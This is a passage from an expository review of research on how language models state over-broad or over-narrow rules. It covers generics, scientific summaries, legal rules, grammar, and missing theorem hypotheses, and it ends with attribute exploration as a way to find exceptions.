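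The dispute matters less for someone who has to use the rule. A person who silently means "all ducks that could lay eggs" has the right condition in mind, but states the same over-broad rule as a person who never considered the males.

### From ordinary text to universal rules

In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) expected language models to show the same habit because they learn from human writing. For stated rules, the hypothesis is that the training text contains "birds fly" far more often than any sentence that lists the flightless birds, so a model asked for a rule without exceptions puts "all" in front of the common sentence.

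On this account, the model doesn't mention penguins even though it has learned that they can't fly. A model that had never learned this would write the same rule for a different reason, so a test has to check both the rule and whether the model has learned the exception.

Allaway and colleagues did this for 1,000 generics about animals. In separate prompts, they asked models whether, for example, all birds can fly and whether penguins cannot. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rejected the universal sentence and accepted the exception in about 71% of cases. Ignorance of the exception could explain only about 2% of cases. These figures imply that the two models accepted both contradictory sentences in roughly a quarter of cases.

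This result supports the hypothesis because it largely rules out ignorance. But the models only had to answer yes or no to a sentence that someone else had written, and a tendency to answer "yes" could produce the same contradiction.

### What happens when the prompt supplies the exception

In a larger test with 10,488 generics, Allaway and colleagues asked four models for the five best words to put in front of a sentence such as "birds can fly". They counted an answer as overgeneralization if the five words included "all" or "every". This standard is harsh because a model that put "most" first and "all" fifth still failed.

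Another prompt included an exception: birds can fly, but penguins cannot, and therefore which birds can fly? With the exception added, GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggested "all" or "every" less often, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 suggested them more often. The format may partly explain this, since "therefore" is an odd word to put after an exception. When the prompt stated the exception and then asked "Can all birds fly?", GPT-3.5 Turbo made fewer mistakes than without the exception. Llama 2 still made more, but it also answered "no" to most of the ordinary generics, so it probably couldn't handle the questions.

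GPT-4 often filled the blank with a condition, such as "only female" or "only fertile", instead of choosing between "all" and "some". So it could supply the missing condition at least some of the time when the answer format allowed one.

Telling a model about an exception can also lead it to conclude, without justification, that the exception applies. Allaway and colleagues told models that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, then asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. It doesn't, because the generic allows for hornless sheep, but GPT-4 answered "yes" 98.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 88.5%. When the prompt added that some sheep have no horns because people removed them for safety, GPT-4 still answered "yes" 73% of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure fell to 12%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "yes" 58% of the time when asked whether it follows that a Yeb has *no*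 horns, which doesn't follow either.

### Conclusions that a new fact can cancel

Generics call for a different kind of reasoning from exception-free rules. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is sensible to conclude that Tweety flies. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, one should withdraw that conclusion but keep the sentence "birds fly". Conclusions reached by this default reasoning are *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn them. In deduction, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. If all birds fly, then Tweety must fly, so the rule is false if Tweety is a penguin and can't.

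*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested whether seven models that had accepted a generic sentence, such as "birds fly", would still agree with it after being given an example. When the example was an exception, agreement fell significantly in every model. For abstract sentences of the form "birds have property P", it fell to zero in four of them.

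Leidinger and colleagues describe this as similar to human reasoning. But they also say that people still accept "birds fly" after hearing about penguins, so the models seem to have treated the generic more like a strict rule. That reading is uncertain, because agreement also fell after examples that supported the generic. In the abstract set, Mixtral's agreement dropped below 10% after supporting examples, and agreement in five of the seven models dropped below 20% after unrelated examples. The models may have changed their answers because being asked again implied that the first answer was wrong. So if a model withdraws a rule after a user presents a counterexample, the user can't be sure that the counterexample was the reason.

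*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* compares generics with universal sentences more directly. The experimenters gave 28 models some facts and asked whether a conclusion followed deductively. The right answer was "no" in the version with a generic and "yes" in the version where the general sentence began with "all". The table shows how often the models answered "yes" on average, with birds in place of the various subjects.

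| Other facts and conclusion | "Yes" after "birds fly" | "Yes" after "all birds fly" |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 75% | 75% |
| Tweety doesn't fly, so Tweety isn't a bird | 66% | 69% |
| Tweety is a bird and a sparrow, so Tweety flies | 69% | 68% |
| Whales swim and Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies | 70% | 65% |

Adding the word "all" made almost no difference. (The comparison is less clear in the other four patterns, where adding "all" makes the facts conflict with one another.) We would expect this result if models read generics as universal, but also if they confused "follows deductively" with "is a reasonable guess". Some of the weaker models may have answered "yes" to most questions, which would have the same effect on the averages.

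The models did much better when the task was default reasoning itself. Claude 3 Opus got 96.5% right on a set of uncontroversial problems. But when prompted to reason step by step, models that had scored above 75% lost 11 percentage points on average. Llama 2 Chat 70B lost 42 points and an early GPT-4 lost 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and two versions of GPT-4o gained 5 and 17 points.

In some of the wrong answers, the models' explanations treat exceptions as counterexamples to the generic. That is a mistake in default reasoning, but it is what a user who wants an exception-free rule would want. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes models overlook exceptions, and such reasoning may even help models find them. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, before models that reason at length became common.

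### Limits that disappear from summaries

A model that summarizes a study doesn't have to remember exceptions, because the limits of the finding are in the text it is given. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was a generic, used the present tense or recommended an action.

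Of the 100 medical abstracts in their sample, 80 had only restricted conclusions and the other 20 already had a broad one. Their counts for the newer models show how often a summary broadened a restricted abstract or narrowed a broad one. The last column shows the results when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broadened | Narrowed | Broadened when told to be accurate |
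|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 10% | 91% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 60% | 15% | 76% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 33% | 25% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 10% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 15% | 10% |

LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly tended to broaden claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened and narrowed them at about the same rate, which looks more like occasional error than bias. Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee offer only guesses about why.

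Some of the broader summaries left out important conditions. One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them, and left out the dose, the period and the comparison. But DeepSeek's summary of a study on weight-loss surgery kept both the patient group and the comparison, and counted as too broad only because it changed "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated". The percentages in the table are therefore higher than the share of summaries that dropped a condition.

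These results don't fit well with the idea that models merely copy human habits. Expert summaries in a medical newsletter were not significantly broader than the original articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries. But these experts write for doctors, and models have also learned from news stories and advertising, so they may have copied the habit from there. The large differences between models are harder to explain this way, since their developers probably used much of the same public text.

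Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the cause may be a later stage of training, in which people rate answers and may prefer confident ones. They didn't test this. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when they set the randomness of the output to zero, so that a model nearly always chose the most likely next word. This suggests that the restricted wording was often the most likely, and that the models produced broader wording by chance.

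### Reading broadly and writing broadly

Models might write broad claims because they read the original claims broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (50 runs per model) to rate how widely 18 research conclusions apply, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

Psychologists rated the conclusions about 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. The models were also more likely to accept the conclusions, which is sometimes reasonable because their training data may include other studies with the same result.

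The gap between models and laypeople grew when the conclusions were in the past tense rather than generic, by 0.20 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.28 for DeepSeek. If the generic form were responsible for the gap, it should have shrunk. The models seem to have applied scientific findings broadly regardless of wording.

Peters and colleagues also asked models and people how best to report that a treatment had worked in a study. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of runs, compared with 6% of people. DeepSeek chose it in only 4% of runs, although its ratings had shown the broadest reading of such sentences. Two models provide only weak evidence, but the results suggest that a model's tendency to read claims broadly is separate from its tendency to write broad claims.

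### Why models accept generics

In October 2026, Abassy and colleagues studied why models judge generics as they do. They asked twelve models to rate how acceptable each sentence was, how common and how distinctive the property was, whether the sentence was accurate, and whether it claimed too much. The models weighed commonness against distinctiveness much as people do, though less clearly. Their judgments depended most on whether they considered the sentence accurate.

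In six small models, the researchers also found a direction in each model's internal state that corresponds to accuracy and pushed the state along it while the model read a sentence. This raised the acceptability rating, on a scale from −3 to 3, by 0.6 to 2.5 points per unit of push, while a random push changed it by about 0.1 at most. Pushing along the direction for "claims too much" lowered the rating in every model.

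The experiment provides evidence of what causes a model to accept "birds fly", which isn't a mistake, but not of why a model would leave out the exception for penguins when it states a rule. It also suggests that these models can represent that a sentence overgeneralizes, which they would need to do to correct an over-broad rule.

In the same small models, the researchers also put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each generic and recorded which word made the rest of the sentence most probable. "All" fitted best for the most common properties and "some" for the rarest. The models therefore don't turn every generic into a universal sentence, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. However, "all" can still be wrong for a property with only a few exceptions.

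### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments asked models to write exception-free rules in their own words or varied how often generics appeared in the training text. They show a pattern similar to the human one, but it could have other causes. For example, the rule that a character who was present knows what happened may lack an exception for sleeping characters because the practice stories never included any. A model may also fail, as human annotators do, to think of an exception that it would recognize at once.

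Experimenters could separate these causes by training copies of one model on invented animals. Suppose that most kinds of dax glow but blue daxes don't. Every copy would read the same facts about each kind of dax, including the blue ones. The copies would differ only in one repeated sentence:

| Copy | Repeated sentence |
|---|---|
| Generic | Daxes glow. |
| Qualified | All daxes except blue ones glow. |
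| Control | Daxes live near rivers. |

Each copy would then answer whether blue daxes glow and, in a separate conversation, state a rule without exceptions about which daxes glow. Only the cases in which it gets the blue daxes right should count, since the others could be due to ignorance. The effect of the generic is the difference

$$\Pr(\text{exception omitted} \mid \text{generic}) - \Pr(\text{exception omitted} \mid \text{control})$$

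over many invented kinds. If the hypothesis is right, this difference should be positive and should grow as the generic appears more often. Repeating the test after the stage of training in which people rate answers would show whether that stage adds to the problem. The earlier experiments with invented functions suggest that such a test is feasible, because a model learned rules from planted examples and could state them later.

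If an existing model's training text is public, researchers could count how often each generic sentence appears in it and compare the counts with the rules the model writes. This would take fewer resources but be less conclusive, because the sentences people most often repeat without a qualification may also be the ones whose exceptions are least familiar.

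## Rules with a written authority: law, grammar and mathematics

Statutes usually state who is exempt, mathematicians state the conditions of a theorem, and grammars list many irregular forms, whereas everyday writing seldom mentions exceptions such as that male ducks don't lay eggs. In law, mathematics and grammar, a tester can therefore look up the right rule instead of depending on which exceptions annotators happen to think of.

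### Elements and exceptions in law

Lawyers call the conditions of a legal rule its elements. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Chinese law. A company forbids a salesperson to sign contracts worth more than 500,000 yuan. A client checks with the company's finance department, which confirms the salesperson's position but doesn't mention the limit. The salesperson then signs a contract for 1 million yuan and stamps it with the company's seal. The contract binds the company, because the client had good reason to believe that the salesperson was authorized to sign it.

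This rule has three elements: the salesperson appeared to have authority, the client didn't know otherwise, and the client took reasonable care. A model can state the rule too broadly or too narrowly.

| Mistake in the stated rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Also requires the company to have been at fault | Over-narrow: the company escapes contracts that do bind it |
| Leaves out that the client must not have known | Over-broad: the company is bound even to clients who knew about the limit |

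*LexAgentHallu* has separate labels for misstated elements and omitted exceptions, but the distinction isn't always clear. The checklist for this case lists the client's good faith as an element and the client's bad faith as an exception, although both express the same condition. A model that omits this condition could receive either label. Both mistakes in the table could also count as misstated elements, so even an exact count of that label wouldn't show how many rules were too broad.

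### Questions chosen because models failed them

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 set-ups on 3,414 questions. Fifteen combined one of five general models, such as GPT-5.4, with one of three ways of organizing its work. The other three used small models trained for legal research. All 18 could search for statutes, so their answers mix recalled rules with extracted ones.

The results include error rates for groups of labels, but not separate rates for misstated elements or omitted exceptions. In every set-up, at least 87.5% of attempts contained a legal error of some kind, such as an invented statute or a wrong deadline.

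That figure is not a base rate for lawyers' ordinary questions, which would include many easier ones. More than half of the test questions (1,872) are closed, meaning that they have a fixed answer, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the closed questions that six other models each got wrong four times out of four.

The grading may also have raised the figure. A language model checked each attempt for up to 19 kinds of legal error, and one error was enough for the attempt to count toward the figure. If it checked for 15 kinds, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it would report an error in 54% of perfect answers. Its verdicts agreed with those of legal experts 86.9% of the time.

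For omitted exceptions, by contrast, the definition hides some mistakes. The grader was to count an omission only if the exception decided the case and leaving it out made the final answer wrong. Suppose a model states that anyone who breaks a contract must pay damages, without mentioning the exemption for events such as earthquakes. If the case involves no such event, the omission doesn't count. The stated rule is still too broad, although ignoring the omission makes sense when judging legal advice.

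On average, 68% of attempts that correctly answered a closed question still contained a legal error. If the grader followed its instructions, it did not count omitted exceptions as errors, so the share of attempts that stated an incomplete or incorrect rule could be higher.

### Rules inferred from court cases

Models can also infer legal rules from judgments. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Rule Induction*, gave models sets of five to ten Chinese court cases and asked for the rules behind them. They removed references to statutes to discourage recall, though a model could still have recognized the law from the facts. Legal researchers wrote the reference rules, some of which were explicit in statutes and others implicit in how judges decide.

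| Model | Stated rules that were correct | Explicit rules found | Implicit rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 66% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 81% | 42% | 14% |

When prompted to reason step by step, all ten models got a larger share of their stated rules right but found fewer of the reference rules. They seem to have become more cautious, which helps a user who needs every rule to be true but not one who needs a full list.

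Fan and colleagues found that models often generalized too far, but they required a correct rule to fit only more than half of the cases in its set, so it could have exceptions. One pattern they mention is that men often receive harsher sentences than women for comparable crimes. This may be true of Chinese courts, but it is a tendency, so a model that stated it as a rule without exceptions would be wrong.

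### Right for another state or another year

Legal rules also depend on place and date, but people rarely mention these when they are obvious. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) studied this with Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits as percentages of the federal poverty level. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol about the July 2025 limits for pregnancy, infants and parents, and analysed only the answers that stayed the same each time a question was repeated.

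Claude incorrectly gave Oklahoma's limit for parents as 41%, which was Iowa's limit. It had also been Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and in 2022 under a different way of counting income. Claude might have confused two states, two dates or two definitions, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Claude gave 62 stable wrong answers and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68. When Feng compared these answers only with other states' current limits, 37 of Claude's and 47 of GPT's seemed to come from the wrong state. After Feng added federal thresholds and the state's own records, including its earlier limits, just 8 of Claude's answers and 15 of GPT's matched only other states' limits. More than half of each model's wrong answers matched at least two documented rules.

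Some matches may be accidental. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Massachusetts's limit for pregnancy as 305%, which is the limit in Missouri and West Virginia. But the correct figure is 205%, so the model may have got one digit wrong.

These questions were about single numbers, but any rule built on such numbers has the same problem. "A parent with an income of up to 41% of the poverty level qualifies for Medicaid" is too broad because it leaves out the state and the date, and it is false wherever the limit is lower. A user who asks for a legal rule should ask the model to include the state and date.

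### Exceptions to exceptions

A model given the full text of a rule still has to work out how its exceptions fit together. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested this with 225 cases from four areas. One area was an invented law on spacecraft crews, which requires applicants to have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case.

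Written without nesting, an applicant with h flight hours meets the requirement if

$$(h \geq 500 \wedge \text{licence}) \;\vee\; (\text{age} \geq 60 \wedge \neg\,\text{orbital}) \;\vee\; h \geq 1000$$

An applicant who meets any one of the three parts qualifies. A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies under the third part, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant every time in March 2026. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age.

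| Model | Correct in March 2026 (of 68) | Correct in April 2026 (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | Not repeated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | Not repeated |

In March, the models' only mistakes were rejecting people who qualified, as if they were following a rule that was too narrow. The mistakes were also consistent. When Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten more times on each of the seven cases it had failed, it got all 70 answers wrong. A prompt that pointed out the exemptions reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four but led to 20 wrong acceptances.

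By April, Claude Opus 4.6 got six of those seven cases right with the same prompt and model name. Simpson and colleagues attribute the change to an unannounced update. The two strongest models had no trouble with the spacecraft law, so this is not a fixed weakness of language models.

Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder cases about construction insurance. On one of them, three of four set-ups gave the same answer, which differed from the expected one. The lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the expected answers for this area, and no insurance specialist checked them, so the three set-ups' answer may be a reasonable reading of an unclear text.

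The company behind the study also sells a rule engine, which scored 100%. This score shows little, because the engine and the expected answers follow the same formal rules and would agree even if those rules misstated the law.

These tests asked models to apply a rule they were given, not to state one. A model that rejects the 59-year-old might still summarize the law correctly, much as models can define a concept and then misjudge an example of it.

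### Explaining a grammar rule and using it

Something similar happens with grammar. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, had five models choose the more grammatical sentence from pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. One pair was:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

The first sentence is grammatical and the second isn't. "Ever" needs a word such as "only" or "nobody" that applies to the part of the sentence containing "ever". In the second sentence, "only" applies just to Danielle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that both sentences contain "only" and "ever", concluded that both were grammatical, and chose the second as clearer. Its reasoning amounts to the over-broad rule that "ever" is allowed in any sentence with "only".

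Scheinberg and colleagues then had a strong model explain each grammar rule and added the explanation to the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy on words like "ever" rose from 73% to 99%. The table shows its average accuracy over eight difficult areas of English grammar.

| Explanation in the prompt | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| An unrelated rule | 76% |
| All the rules together | 78% |
| The relevant rule | 90% |

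GPT-4o could evidently use the right rule when somebody picked it out, but it had trouble finding the rule in a longer text. A model that has read a whole statute book could have the same problem.

The experimenters conclude that models can explain rules that they don't consistently apply. Their results only partly support this, because the explanation often came from a different model. The request for an explanation also included good and bad sample sentences, so the model could have inferred the rule from them instead of recalling it.

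The experimenters checked only a few explanations by hand, and at least some seem to have been misleading. On sentences that test which verbs can take which objects, GPT-3.5 scored 79% with explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It scored 47% with another set of explanations, which is slightly worse than guessing, but 70% with an explanation of an unrelated rule.

### Grammar beyond the major languages

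Models know much less about the grammar of most other languages. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions made from the World Atlas of Language Structures. The atlas covers 192 features, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns, across 2,660 languages. It has more than 76,000 entries, though not every feature is recorded for every language.

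GPT-4o did best, with 36.7% of its answers correct. All the models beat random guessing, but none beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer for each feature. If 60% of languages put the adjective after the noun, for example, this strategy gets 60% of those questions right without any knowledge of the individual languages. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the strategy takes the most common answer from the atlas, which the models couldn't consult.

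Accuracy was higher for languages with more text online, and the size of a language's Wikipedia predicted accuracy better than the language's family or location did. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have probably improved, but their training data may contain little about languages with hardly any written text.

The atlas records usual patterns rather than rules without exceptions, and the questions don't test whether a model can state such rules. For example, the atlas classifies English as a language in which adjectives come before nouns. That is the usual order, but English also has "attorney general" and "time immemorial". A model could agree with the atlas on every question and still be wrong if it added "always" to its answer.

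### What the hypotheses of a theorem do

A theorem is an exception-free rule with a proof. Mathematicians call its preconditions hypotheses. For example, one can cancel a common factor from both sides of an equation if the factor isn't zero:

$$\forall a,b,c\;\bigl(c \neq 0 \wedge ac = bc \;\rightarrow\; a = b\bigr)$$

Without the hypothesis that c isn't zero, the rule is over-broad. A counterexample is 1 × 0 = 2 × 0, since 1 doesn't equal 2. An old trick uses the missing hypothesis to "prove" that 2 = 1. It starts with two equal numbers, x = y, neither of which is zero:

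1. Multiply both sides by x, which gives x² = xy.
2. Subtract y², which gives x² − y² = xy − y².
3. Factor both sides, which gives (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y).
4. Cancel x − y, which gives x + y = y.
5. Since x = y, this means 2y = y, so 2 = 1.

The fourth step is wrong, because x − y is zero. The cancellation rule is true, but the step uses it outside its hypotheses.

Language models make the same kind of mistake in geometry. Pythagoras's theorem requires a right angle, but *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports tests in which models often applied it because the words "right triangle" appeared, even when the triangle had no right angle.

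The errors in *MathlibLemma* (2026) are closer to the question of how often stated rules lack conditions, because there the models had to write the theorems themselves. They wrote small results of the kind that mathematicians use without bothering to publish, in the proof language Lean. Experts then examined a sample. They could prove most of the results, but 31 defeated both them and the models:

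- 25 lacked a hypothesis, such as that a set isn't empty or that a function is continuous.
- Five were false as stated, for reasons that included applying a fact too widely and overlooking special cases. Lean defines division by zero as giving zero, for instance, so "x divided by x is 1" is false in Lean when x is zero.

Missing hypotheses therefore made up 81% of these failures, though the share of all results that lacked one must have been much lower. The 81% figure suggests that when a model's theorem is wrong, it is usually missing a condition rather than based on a false idea, at least for simple results in a formal language.

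### Eight proofs with an unsupported step

Mistakes of this kind are harder to see in an ordinary written proof. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote, each in a single attempt. The problems came from First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems from early 2026. Public models such as GPT-5.2 Pro had produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

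None of the eight proofs solved its problem, and each relied on at least one important unsupported claim. In one, the model stated that two probability distributions were equivalent and called this a "fundamental result". The claim is false in three dimensions, the case the question asked about. The rest of the argument followed correctly from that claim.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a program to find such claims. It looked for phrases such as "well-known" and "clearly", and a language model then judged each sentence that contained one. The program found unsupported claims in four of the proofs. It missed the other four, which applied a real theorem or formula where it doesn't hold. A search for suspicious phrases can't detect such a mistake, and neither can a check of the citations, because the theorem exists, so someone has to check whether the problem satisfies the theorem's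 hypotheses.

Eight proofs are a small sample, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose three problems on which other models were already known to have made mistakes of this kind or invented sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also far from the strongest model even at the time. The audit shows how a proof can be convincing despite a missing hypothesis, but it doesn't measure how often current models make this mistake.

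### What a proof checker catches

A proof checker makes the comparison automatically. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians rewrite proofs in Lean to avoid checking them repeatedly by hand. Anyone who uses a theorem in Lean must supply a proof of each of its hypotheses. The fourth step of the trick would require a proof that x − y isn't zero. No such proof exists when x = y, so Lean would reject the step.

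*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a similar mistake in formal proofs, in which a model applies a rule of logic to a statement it hasn't established. In that test, weaker models often failed first on syntax, while stronger models' first errors were more often logical ones like this.

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing large numbers of machine-checked proofs. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Most of the results took an average of about three hours of computing time each, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. A proof that Lean has checked can't apply a theorem without meeting its conditions,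 even if the model's first attempts did.

But Lean also accepts proofs of over-narrow and vacuous theorems, because such theorems are true. For example, it would accept the cancellation rule with the needless hypothesis that c is greater than 10. As with program specifications, a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted.

The formal proof may also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two separate proofs. Anyone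 relying on a checked theorem should therefore read the Lean statement as well as the English one.

### Three kinds of authority

The written rules in these fields differ in how complete they are and how easily a tester can consult them.

| Field | Completeness | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Many exceptions are in writing, but judges interpret terms such as "reasonable" | Mostly public, but spread over statutes, guidance and court decisions |
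| Grammar | Reference works describe the main patterns and some exceptions | Good for major languages, poor for many others |
| Mathematics | The hypotheses of a proved theorem cover every case | Good for published theorems, and a growing number are in a form that computers can check |

Mathematics is the only one of the three fields where a tester can prove that a rule has no exceptions. A model that leaves out a hypothesis when stating a mathematical rule has made a definite mistake, even if experts would have filled it in.

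In law, leaving out an exception is often a definite error. But a rule that matches the text of a statute may still be incomplete, because the exception may be in another statute or a court may have created one after the model's training ended. The tester also has to specify the jurisdiction and date before marking a rule wrong.

A grammar book is a weaker authority because it describes how people speak. If a model states a rule that agrees with the book but a native speaker produces a counterexample, the book may need correcting.

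## Questioning a model about the cases its rule covers

Even when no statute or proof checker can settle whether a rule is right, a user can question the model about particular cases. Suppose that a model states a rule about which metals are solid at room temperature, and the user then asks it about mercury in a new conversation. There are four possible results:

| The rule implies that mercury is | The model answers that it is | Without an outside standard | With an outside standard |
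|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Liquid | Contradiction | The rule is wrong |
| Liquid | Solid | Contradiction | The answer is wrong |
| Solid | Solid | Agreement | Both are wrong |
| Liquid | Liquid | Agreement | Both are right about mercury |

Either kind of contradiction reveals a mistake. Choosing the cases is the hard part, because questions about iron and copper would never expose the missing exception.

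### Attribute exploration

One way to choose the cases is attribute exploration, a procedure from formal concept analysis. Rudolf Wille's research group in Darmstadt began to develop this branch of mathematics around 1980. The procedure starts from a table that shows which objects have which attributes. *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (Vargas-García and Wachtel, 2024) uses a table of the planets, from which a computer can read off rules such as "every medium-sized planet is far from the sun and has a moon".

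The computer needs no help with the planets, because the table lists them all. Nobody can list every animal, so attribute exploration starts with a few and relies on an expert. The procedure proposes a rule of the form "everything with A also has B", and the expert either confirms it or adds a counterexample to the table.

Suppose that the attributes are having feathers, flying and laying eggs, and that the table contains only the sparrow, which has all three. (A kind of animal counts as laying eggs if its females do.) The exploration then takes four questions:

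| Question | Expert's answer |
|---|---|
| Does every animal have feathers, fly and lay eggs? | No, a bat flies but does neither of the others. |
| Does every animal fly? | No, a penguin has feathers and lays eggs but doesn't fly. |
| Does every animal that lays eggs have feathers? | No, a honeybee flies and lays eggs but has no feathers. |
| Does every animal that has feathers lay eggs? | Yes. |

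To form a question, the procedure takes a set of attributes A, beginning with the empty set. It finds the animals in the table that have every attribute in A, and then the set A″ of all attributes that these animals share. It asks whether the rule

$$A \rightarrow A''$$

also holds outside the table. In the third question, A is "lays eggs". The only egg-layers in the table at that point are the sparrow and the penguin, which both have feathers, so the procedure proposes that all egg-layers do. If A″ contains nothing beyond A, there is nothing to ask. "Flies" needs no question for this reason, because the sparrow, the bat and the honeybee have nothing else in common.

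The final table contains four animals:

| Animal | Has feathers | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | × | × | × |
| Bat | | × | |
| Penguin | × | | × |
| Honeybee | | × | × |

With three attributes, there are 12 possible rules that infer one attribute from one, both or neither of the other two. Two of them are true: feathered animals lay eggs, and feathered animals that fly lay eggs. The second follows from the first, so the one confirmed rule covers both. Each of the other ten has a counterexample in the table. The result is complete in the sense that it settles all 12 rules.

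The final set of rules is complete only for the chosen attributes. A table with columns for "metal" and "solid" but none for melting point can contain a counterexample to "all metals are solid", but not the condition that would correct the rule. The procedure is also limited to Horn rules, which join their conditions with "and" and can't have a conclusion such as "flies or swims". Borchmann and colleagues write that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the final set. They also consider an exact set rarely useful in practice, because special cases can produce artificial rules.

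### What one wrong answer does

The guarantee also requires an expert who never makes a mistake. If the expert forgets about insects and fish and answers "yes" to the third question, the procedure records that every animal that lays eggs has feathers. It then skips the question about animals that fly and lay eggs, because the recorded rule already implies that they have feathers, so the honeybee never comes up. The exploration ends normally with the false result that animals have feathers if and only if they lay eggs.

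A mistake in the table has the opposite effect. If the expert records that penguins don't lay eggs, the table contains a counterexample to the true rule that animals with feathers lay eggs. The procedure then proposes only the narrower rule that flying animals with feathers lay eggs.

A language model makes too many mistakes for the guarantee to hold. If its answers don't contradict each other, the result still describes those answers accurately, whether or not they are true of animals.

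### Rules drawn from a model's answers

Such a description can be useful in itself. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) used a related algorithm to extract rules from four versions of BERT and RoBERTa, early models that fill in a missing word. The algorithm chose a combination of birth period, continent, occupation and gender, and a program turned it into a sentence with a blank for the pronoun, such as one about a dancer born in Africa after 1970. The combination counted as possible if the model filled the blank with the pronoun for that gender.

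The algorithm also needs confirmation that its set of rules is correct, which a language model can't provide. Blum and colleagues therefore compared the rules with the model's answers on a batch of random combinations and used any disagreement as the next counterexample. With up to 200 of these checks, every model yielded the same five rules in all ten runs. According to these rules, no nurse is a man, and no priest, mathematician, footballer or banker is a woman.

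The rules are plainly false as descriptions of the world, but Blum and colleagues reasonably present them as evidence of the models' bias. The models never stated these rules. A newer model could show the same pronoun preferences and still answer correctly that men can be nurses.

The method also exaggerates the model's tendencies, because it records only which pronoun is more probable. For a male nurse born in 1905, the model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%. If "she" had led by only 51% to 49% in every sentence about nurses, the algorithm would have extracted the same rule, with no exceptions.

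The random checks weren't really necessary in this experiment. A sentence could specify one of five periods, one of nine continents and one of ten occupations, or leave any of these open, so there were at most 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 different sentences. The experimenters could have tried them all, whereas a single run with 200 checks took about 13 hours even for the smaller models.

### Rules about rare diseases

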